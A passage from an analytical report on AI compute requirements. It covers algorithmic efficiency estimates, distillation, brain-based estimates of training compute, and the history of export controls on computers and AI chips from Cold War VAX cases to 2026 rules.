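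Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed ability has fallen 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. The first two, whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used, account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

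The factor of 352 is the least certain of these. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Even if the gap between the LSTM and Transformer trends were 25 percent larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. But nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not use alternative datasets or cover methods from after 2023.

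### What a small developer gains

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. A developer limited to the smaller run would get only the doubling, even if large companies reported much bigger gains.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in about a decade, or 1.3-fold a year. This is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years. They also find that most of the benefit of better algorithms went to developers whose budgets were growing.

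Some of the measured progress may therefore come from growing budgets rather than new ideas. Suppose developers had invented nothing after the Transformer and had only trained larger Transformers each year. Their models would seem to become more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs of the same ability, but would show no improvement over the first Transformers. So the past rate of progress is a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to match today's models will fall, unless researchers keep finding methods that beat today's Transformers.

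However, one H100 at 40 percent utilization performs 10^16 FLOP in only 25 seconds. A server with eight of them would reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about seven weeks, for around $18,000. By the study's figures, a group with one rented server could already get the whole 3,360-fold saving. It would be at a disadvantage only if newer methods give much larger gains at the scale of frontier runs. That is plausible, but these experiments were run at far smaller scales.

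Small developers may also lack the best methods and data. Mertens and colleagues found that, for the same compute and release period, Microsoft's models performed as if they had 61 times as much compute as those of small developers. For DeepSeek, the factor was 2.3. Much of Microsoft's advantage may come from its Phi models, which were trained on text generated by other models. Models from the same company also differed in efficiency by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

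Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to compute. Efficiency mattered much more for less capable models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The smaller amount would cost around $3,500 on rented H100s.

When the study includes small developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent falls nearly 8,000-fold. This seems to conflict with the idea that small developers gain little. But 15 percent is a low score, and the smallest model to reach it may have been tuned for this kind of exam or trained on a larger model's outputs.

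### Repeating old models cheaply

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 chips, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later published nanochat, a short program for training a small chatbot. Willison (2025) reports that in October 2025 nanochat needed about 12 hours on eight H100s, or roughly $290, to train a model slightly better than GPT-2. By January 2026 it needed 3.04 hours and $73, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. By March it needed about two hours, mostly because the dataset had changed.

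Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a good part of this. A TPU v3 chip has a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly an eighth of an H100's, so OpenAI's run used about 27 times as much computing capacity as the January run. If OpenAI's 32 "chips" were boards with four chips each, as the $8 hourly price suggests, it used about 110 times as much. The compute needed for GPT-2's level of ability therefore fell by something like 1.6- to 2-fold a year.

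Progress was much faster in a contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the training time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, then barely changed for six months before dropping to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Some of the tricks made the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations. But a 19-fold speedup in under two years suggests that small-scale gains can be larger than Gundlach's experiments found, at least when many people work on one target.

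In an older study cited by Ho and colleagues, researchers retrained open image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That is a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year, closer to GPT-2's rate, and would bring AlexNet's 5 × 10^17 FLOP down to 1.1 × 10^16.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, became famous for its low cost. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

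6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two figures are consistent if the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. They cover only the final training, because DeepSeek explicitly left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed ability falls depend heavily on the choice of starting model. DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests DeepSeek published, five months after Meta had used 12 times as much compute. That would imply a drop of more than 300-fold a year. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and used about six times as much compute, which implies a drop of only threefold a year. This second rate is somewhat too low, since V3 was better than the original GPT-4.

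### How much distillation saves

Distillation from a stronger model can save a follower a lot of compute. In an early example that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, a Google language model, with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so somebody who had to train both models would need 103 percent of BERT's compute.

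Distillation probably explains part of why followers need so little compute, but the evidence doesn't suggest it explains most of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their sixfold estimate. Including them lowered the estimate to about fivefold, so the known distilled models weren't what made progress look fast. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may have used it too.

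Scher compares two of Alibaba's models as a test case. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. Alibaba trained the final version of the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. But the base versions of the two models, before post-training, were already very close in ability, so most of the saving must have come from pretraining. The pretraining data may also have included text from other models.

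DeepSeek likewise used outputs from its own reasoning model, R1, in V3's post-training. That phase took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, so R1's outputs cannot explain why pretraining took so little compute. Outsiders can't tell how much of the pretraining data came from other companies' models.

Scher argues that estimates of catch-up should include distilled models, because followers will normally have existing models to learn from. This is reasonable for predicting how an ability spreads after a company releases a model or sells access to it, but it doesn't apply to an ability that no model has yet. As Ho notes, a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train can use distillation to make a model that needs less compute, but not to reach greater ability with another 10^25 FLOP. If a restriction prevents anyone from training the first dangerous model, a violator has no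 such model to distill.

### Where the two kinds of study agree and clash

The estimates are easier to compare when each is listed with what it counts. The yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues and for small runs in Gundlach's study were calculated from the studies' totals.

| Study | What it counts | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, with no experiments on data | 2.1× for large runs, about 1.3× at 10^16 FLOP |
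| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining methods and data quality | 2.7× (1.8–6.4×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Improvements that all developers shared | About 3.5× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, without known distilled models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho (2026) | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
| Scher | Catch-up, including post-training and distillation | 16–60× |

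Both the experiments and the studies of published models show that the compute needed for a fixed ability has fallen quickly for large models. Even a 2.1-fold fall each year is faster than the growth in chip performance per dollar. Both also show that frontier models have improved more from added compute than from better methods. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the gains in predicting text to scale.

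The studies reach different conclusions about whether efficiency progress depends on time or on scale. Most studies of published models assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption fails for the Transformer, the most important change. Their total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. They suggest that the difference could come from better data, improved ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations, or from an error in their own extrapolation.

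Scale can't be the whole explanation either. Ho observes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. If he is right, smaller developers could benefit too, provided they can get the data.

Someone trying to get around a compute limit would be repeating what others had already done, so the faster catch-up rates apply while companies continue to release stronger models. If the limit also stopped the training of stronger models, violators would have no better models to distill, and nobody could benefit from methods that work only in larger runs. The rate would then probably be closer to the slower ones at the top of the table, though better data and new methods for small runs could still lower the compute a violator needed.

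## What theory and the brain suggest about the minimum

Efficiency studies measure how much compute known methods have saved. The evidence on how much an undiscovered method could save is indirect. It includes arguments about what a task involves and the example of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. AI researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence since the 1970s.

### Was early AI short of power or of ideas?

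John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," thought hardware was never the main obstacle. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them." A well-equipped AI laboratory of 1977 had a PDP-10, the kind of computer that later ran XCON at about 2 MIPS. McCarthy believed that if a program needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers don't yet understand the task. He gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and predicted that better understanding would produce human-level chess programs that needed far less computation.

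McCarthy was right that a program could play chess well with far less computing than brute force requires. He put the brute-force requirement for beating a world champion at 200 million positions a second. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament against strong human players while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist and one of McCarthy's doctoral students, thought early AI had far too little computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he calculated that a PDP-10 was about 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. As a result, he argued, researchers spent their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He compared AI to flight, which is extremely difficult with a heavy steam engine and much easier with a light, powerful engine. Two years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent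 Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that the shortage was distorting the whole field.

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), used Moravec's own figures to argue that he lacked more than computing power. Moravec assumed that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image, and that a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each operation. One picture would then take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL model could process it in nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only power, he should have been able to show a program that understood one picture, however slowly. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the power.

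AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, allows a rough test of both positions. It needs about 1.4 billion operations to label one photograph. A KL, running 1.9 million instructions a second, would have done that in about 12 minutes if it had enough memory. Training AlexNet required 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken the same computer more than 8,000 years. McCarthy was therefore right that a 1970s computer could have run a useful vision program. But people found that program by training a network, and nobody has worked out how to write its weights by hand. Moravec was right that the training needed vastly more computing power.

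Moravec later accepted part of McCarthy's case. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he found it plausible that existing hardware was enough for reasoning, but he called the same idea "preposterous for sensing," because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. XCON fits this division, since it reasoned about a few hundred facts that people had typed in.

### From the retina to the whole brain

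Moravec's best-known estimate of the brain's computing power starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. The calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) has four steps:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
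- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a full image takes 100 million.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, which a computer could match at 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

That is about 50 million times the speed of the computer that ran XCON.

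The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimeter as the retina. The result also depends on whether one scales by volume or by number of neurons. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000 and give 10^12 instructions a second.

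His own estimate rose over the years. As he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he began in the 1970s with 10^12 operations a second, based on a count of switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He then scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

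Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. He rated Deep Blue's specialized chips as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is poor support for the estimate, because programs soon played as well on much slower machines, so good chess takes much less computation than IBM's approach used.

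His record of what robots could do at each speed is more persuasive. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track a complicated gray patch, as smart bombs did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. The best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully handwritten. By 100 MIPS they had so many parameters that automatic learning could set them better than programmers could.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach 10^14 operations a second in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13. His hardware forecast was close, but buyers had no program with human abilities to run on the card.

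### How fast is a brain?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough later estimate. His main method was to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another, and each passes on a pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second. The total is 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to reproduce them all.

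Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 percent, partly because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which limits how many bits the brain can erase each second on its 20 watts. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

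The brain's energy use is weaker evidence about how few operations capable AI could need. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* includes an argument that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. People dispute this, but even if it is correct, it concerns the energy used per operation, and a perfectly efficient machine might still need just as many operations.

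At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain is about as fast as one H100 at its peak. Memory could be a tighter limit. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total, which is more than 1,000 times what an H100 holds.

### The compute in an upbringing

A brain's speed gives an estimate of running compute. For training, the closest human equivalent is growing up. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure an upbringing takes

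10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table repeats the sum for other speeds. The costs assume $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization.

| Assumed speed of the brain | 20 years | 30 years | Cost of 30 years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s (Carlsmith, low) | 6 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^21 | $13,000 | 2 to 3 percent of GPT-3 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Moravec) | 6 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^22 | $130,000 | 20 to 30 percent of GPT-3 |
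| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith, central) | 6 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | $1.3 million | 2 to 3 times GPT-3 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (Carlsmith, high) | 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | $130 million | 3 to 5 times GPT-4 |

By the central estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took about 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up. Every entry in the table is below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

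Ajeya Cotra used the same calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a study of how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. She started with 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^24 FLOP, and multiplied by about 1,000 to allow for methods worse than the brain's. She called that factor somewhat arbitrary but had reasons to make it large. For example, GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. This gave a median of around 10^27 FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

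Cotra was skeptical of this approach. She argued that if it were right, a company could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, yet several companies with that much money had not done so. Companies have since spent that much on single training runs, and economic growth is still far below 30 percent.

She gave more weight to estimates based on neural networks as they were in 2020. These assumed a model that ran on 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and had about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The estimates varied with how much experience the model needed before it could tell whether an attempt had worked. The median was about 10^31 FLOP if a few seconds were enough and 10^38 if it took years.

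The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token reproduces the low end. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter as is common today, would need 6 × 3 × 10^14 × 6 × 10^15 ≈ 10^31 FLOP. The total is that high mostly because of the assumed size of the model. GPT-4 reportedly uses about a thousandth as many parameters per token, and it could do some of the work that Cotra expected from models that learn over short periods, such as writing routine code. Her figures also assumed the methods of 2020. If better methods have cut the compute needed for a fixed ability threefold a year since then, GPT-6 Astra's training run was equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. If they have cut it tenfold a year, the run was equivalent to nearly 10^33 FLOP, well above her lowest median.

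Comparing a training run with an upbringing leaves out evolution, which gave babies brains that were already good at learning. Cotra estimated the total computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. With about 10^21 creatures, most of them tiny worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each, over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP, or 100 trillion times GPT-6 Astra's training run.

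But evolution had to pass on its results through the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the memory that DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters occupy. Someone who knew which parts of the genome mattered, and how to express them as a program, would not have to repeat the search that produced them. Cotra doubted that researchers would find anything so compact soon. A network with so few parameters for the computing it does would be closer to ordinary programming than to current machine learning, and if one were easy to design, developers would already be saving money that way.

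### Could a gaming card be enough?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, gives one of the lowest estimates backed by a detailed argument. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he put a 75 percent chance on a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 being able to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that someone had already invented the right method and spent a few years making it efficient.

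Byrnes uses the lower part of Carlsmith's range for the number of spikes, up to 10^14 a second. He allows 1 FLOP per spike because, on one plausible account, synapses carry out simple logical steps. That gives 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the card's speed. He suggests that the true requirement may be about 100 times lower, since a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He acknowledges that he doesn't justify the figure of 100.

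The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, shows how large such a saving can be. It ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the speed. Programs that reproduced it only well enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes argues that the brain stores less than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory. Commenters attacked this claim most. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that a gaming card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, while each neuron connects to few of its neighbors. Filling in the missing connections with zeros raises the requirement to 10^17 FLOP/s. The same commenter calculated that a card can fetch only about 10^12 bytes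 a second from memory but would need to fetch 10^14, so running one brain-sized model would take 100 cards.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. Storing one byte per connection takes 68 terabytes. The engineer estimated that this would require 960 data-center chips, costing perhaps $50 million in total.

Byrnes replied that both calculations were for copying the brain's wiring onto the chip one connection at a time, which a programmer need not do. The brain may use ten neighboring synapses, or a column of 100 neurons, to do what a chip could do in a few steps. He thinks counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A third commenter objected that Byrnes had assumed language models already hold as much knowledge of language as people do, when the dispute was over how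 much capacity that knowledge takes.

Nobody can settle this disagreement without knowing how the brain works. It matters less for restricting AI than it seems, because even the engineer's 960 chips would draw only about 2 megawatts, too little to stand out among large data centers.

Byrnes says much less about training. He observes that the ratio of training compute to running compute looks about ten million times lower for brains than for language models scaled up to human level, and he has no good explanation. If brain-like AI needed as little compute to learn as a person does, a small group could train it as well as run it. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the extreme case that AI risk writers used to discuss, in which a small team with very little compute builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that becomes superintelligent within weeks.

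### Why learning has been expensive

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that researchers are close to finding a way to build capable AI with little computing power. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers keep making the same mistake. According to the summary in *Transformative AI and Compute*, they build human knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while and then holds them back. The breakthrough later comes from a general method, such as search or learning, that improves as computing power grows.

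Go followed this pattern. In 2007, McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and blamed it on a poor understanding of how people break a position into parts. AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed every human player, had no such understanding built in. It learned by playing against itself, in the largest training run of its time.

Sutton's lesson describes which methods did best while computing power was getting cheaper every year. By the time a researcher had spent ten years finding a method that needed a hundredth of the compute, ordinary chips might have improved a hundredfold. If governments froze the supply of compute, better hardware would be much less likely to make that work redundant. The lesson is therefore weak evidence about how little compute a task needs or what people would discover under a restriction.

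*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) offers a mathematical reason why deep learning needs so much compute. In statistics, prediction error usually falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. A flexible network also needs more parameters as the data grows. With four times as many examples and parameters, training takes 16 times the compute. In general, compute grows at least with the fourth power of performance.

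They used a simulated problem in which only 10 of 1,000 variables mattered to show that flexible models need more data and computation. A model given only those 10 variables needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy, while a model given all 1,000 needed 1,500. Penalizing the larger model for using unnecessary variables reduced that to 175 examples but saved much less computation. A model built by an expert who chose nine variables correctly and one wrongly learned fast at first and then stopped improving. XCON also relied on experts' choices, but DEC paid people to keep correcting them.

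Real networks did much worse than the theoretical limit. Thompson and colleagues estimated from published results on ImageNet, a standard test of labeling photographs, that compute grew with the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. They projected that cutting the error rate from 11.5 percent to 5 percent would take 10^28 FLOP and cost about $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay that, and concluded that progress in deep learning would stall unless it became far more efficient.

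Those projections were too high in every case that can be checked against later results. In 2022 Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9 percent on ImageNet. The projection implies that this would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but CoCa's 2,048 chips could have performed at most 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in the five days of its main training run. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the error rate fell from 46.7 percent in 2020 to 34 percent by 2023. By the same method, reaching 34 percent should have taken roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP, hundreds of times more than any known training run to date.

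The 5 percent target on ImageNet is still unmet, partly because some of the test's labels are wrong. The warning about cost was premature too, since companies proved willing to spend far more than they had in 2020. But Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would need both more compute and better methods. They had estimated that three years of better methods helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute. That is about 2.2-fold a year, close to the slowest rates in later efficiency studies.

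The fourth-power rule constrains only methods that start with little knowledge and fit many parameters to examples. The simulation shows that someone who already knows which variables matter can avoid most of the computation.

### Why nobody can date a cheaper method

The brain shows at most that a certain amount of computation is enough, and no comparable evidence shows that a smaller amount would fail. Proofs that a task needs some minimum amount of computation are rare in computer science, and McCarthy noted that the theory of how hard problems are had so far contributed little to AI. Even proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result is impossible in general. The firmest lower limits come from simple facts, such as how many pixels a program must read or how much knowledge it must store, and they rule out only the smallest machines.

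The estimates for training range from about 10^22 FLOP, for an upbringing that takes little computation, to 10^31 or more, for a network larger than the brain. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, so its arrival was unpredictable. The arrival of an idea that would let it be built with little computation is unpredictable too.

Cotra's argument gives a little evidence that such an idea is hard to find, since it would be worth a lot of money and companies have looked for one for years. Byrnes answers that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a university group or a startup could find a new method and develop it on its existing hardware.

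A method that needs little compute may still take a lot of compute to discover. Moravec argued in 1976 that faster machines would let researchers test competing schemes instead of guessing which would work. McCarthy thought the computers of the day might already be good enough, but agreed that the shortest path to AI might well involve a million times more processing power. If so, limiting compute would also slow the search for methods that could get around the limit, though it is unclear from their arguments by how much.

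## What past and present hardware controls show

Since the Cold War, governments have restricted exports of fast computers to particular countries, first the Soviet Union and its allies and now mainly China. Companies elsewhere have continued to build faster machines. The results of these controls are the best practical evidence of what restricting hardware can achieve.

### VAXes bound for the Soviet Union

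The United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on lists of goods that companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc without permission. The lists covered computers, including models of the VAX, the minicomputer family that XCON configured. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the CIA expected the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to try harder to get Western computers, legally and illegally. These countries also wanted whole industrial processes for making chips. The Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics from the early 1970s to the early 1980s.

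In November 1983 US officials told West Germany that a Swedish container ship, the *Elgaren*, was carrying contraband for the Soviet Union and would stop in Hamburg for seven hours the next day. According to Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*, a judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, and an appeals panel reversed the decision as the deadline approached. The cargo included VAX computers that had come through South Africa. Sweden held four crates of suspected computer equipment at the port of Helsingborg. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reports that Digital Equipment Corporation had apparently delivered the cargo to South Africa.

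The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* called the equipment in Sweden "a complete US missile guiding system" and said it was an hour from being shipped. A VAX was a general-purpose computer that a factory or university could buy, so the description mostly reflects officials' fears. The US Defense Department got the VAXes from Hamburg. According to Tech Monitor, the department traded them to the Air Force for an unwanted IBM computer, used the IBM to track export licenses, and put up a sign dedicating the new computer center to the KGB for funding it.

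Five years later, US Customs arrested a man in Miami who was allegedly trying to send a $1.1 million VAX 8800 to Bulgaria. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the investigation covered six US cities and eight foreign countries. These cases show that customs services could stop a computer once they knew about it, but they don't show how many others got through. A VAX fit into a few crates, and a single machine could run a program like XCON.

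### Speed limits that ordinary computers overtook

In the 1990s the US government decided which computers needed an export license mainly by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these controls several times. It pointed out that MTOPS measured a computer's theoretical speed, not how fast it would do any particular job.

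The table shows the main steps in the limit for countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Compared with 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 | 0.75× |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 1× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 14× |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 | 43× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 95× |

The limit for military buyers doubled about every 11 months between 1996 and 2002. It rose less for civilian buyers, whose limit was already higher in 1996. The 1996 military limit was roughly the peak speed of the Cray-2, a supercomputer from 1985. The 2002 limit was about 1/400 of the speed of an RTX 4090 gaming card.

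The government kept raising the limit because the processors in ordinary office servers got faster every year, and manufacturers put more of them into each machine. The official report behind the 2002 increase predicted that computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be widely sold, according to IT World Canada. If officials set the new limit just high enough to allow such a computer, each processor was rated at about 6,000 MTOPS, three times the 1996 limit for an entire machine. To keep the old limit, the government would have had to require licenses for ordinary office equipment. Buyers could also connect many small computers into a cluster that rivaled a supercomputer.

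GAO wasn't convinced that the government had to raise the limits so often. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase for lacking evidence that exports of fast computers couldn't be controlled. In related testimony, GAO found that subsidiaries of US manufacturers dominated the overseas market and had to obey US rules, so Russia, China and India couldn't freely buy a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign supplier. All three had built fast computers of their own, but with limited capabilities. GAO also judged the 2002 increase poorly justified and too dependent on evidence from the computer industry.

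In 1998 the United States could probably have kept the fastest single machines from those countries for longer, but it could hardly have stopped them from reaching the same speed once they could do so by networking ordinary processors. The government also gave up much of its oversight. GAO reported that after the 1996 increase, the number of licenses the government approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Manufacturers had to do more of the customer screening themselves. In 1997 Congress passed a law that required prior approval for exports above 2,000 MTOPS but let the president raise that threshold. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

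### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. According to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the purpose was to limit the compute that Chinese companies could use for frontier models. The rules have since changed direction several times:

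- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the trained parameters of some models.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.
- **January 2026:** The government began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100, case by case.
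- **November 2026:** The government formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restricted remote access to chips in other countries.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. But the Chinese government wanted companies to depend less on American technology and held back approval for large imports. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

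Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, because the existing rules covered where a chip went, not who used it over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate, made a few weeks before the new rule, that remote access would give China the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Remote access had also complicated export controls on the VAX generation's successors. In 1993 DEC took two powerful new computers off a global network because it feared that letting foreigners use them might count as an export, even though the machines had never left the country. Raeburn (1993) reported in *U.S. Computer May Have Violated Export Regulations* that this also cut off users in the United States.

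Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is

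12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s.

A cluster of that size draws about a megawatt before cooling. In a year at 40 percent utilization, it would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or half the estimate for training GPT-4. The same allowance would cover about 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which could run roughly 1,000 agents. The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips among them.

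It also requires licenses for exporting these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-based buyers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas operators must now identify their end users.

The rule is too recent to have measurably affected models, but it has already stopped at least one deal. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays a report by The Information that the Chinese developer Moonshot canceled a planned $150 million lease of Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Moonshot had gotten most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, which played a vital part in training its Kimi K3 model.

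### How much has leaked

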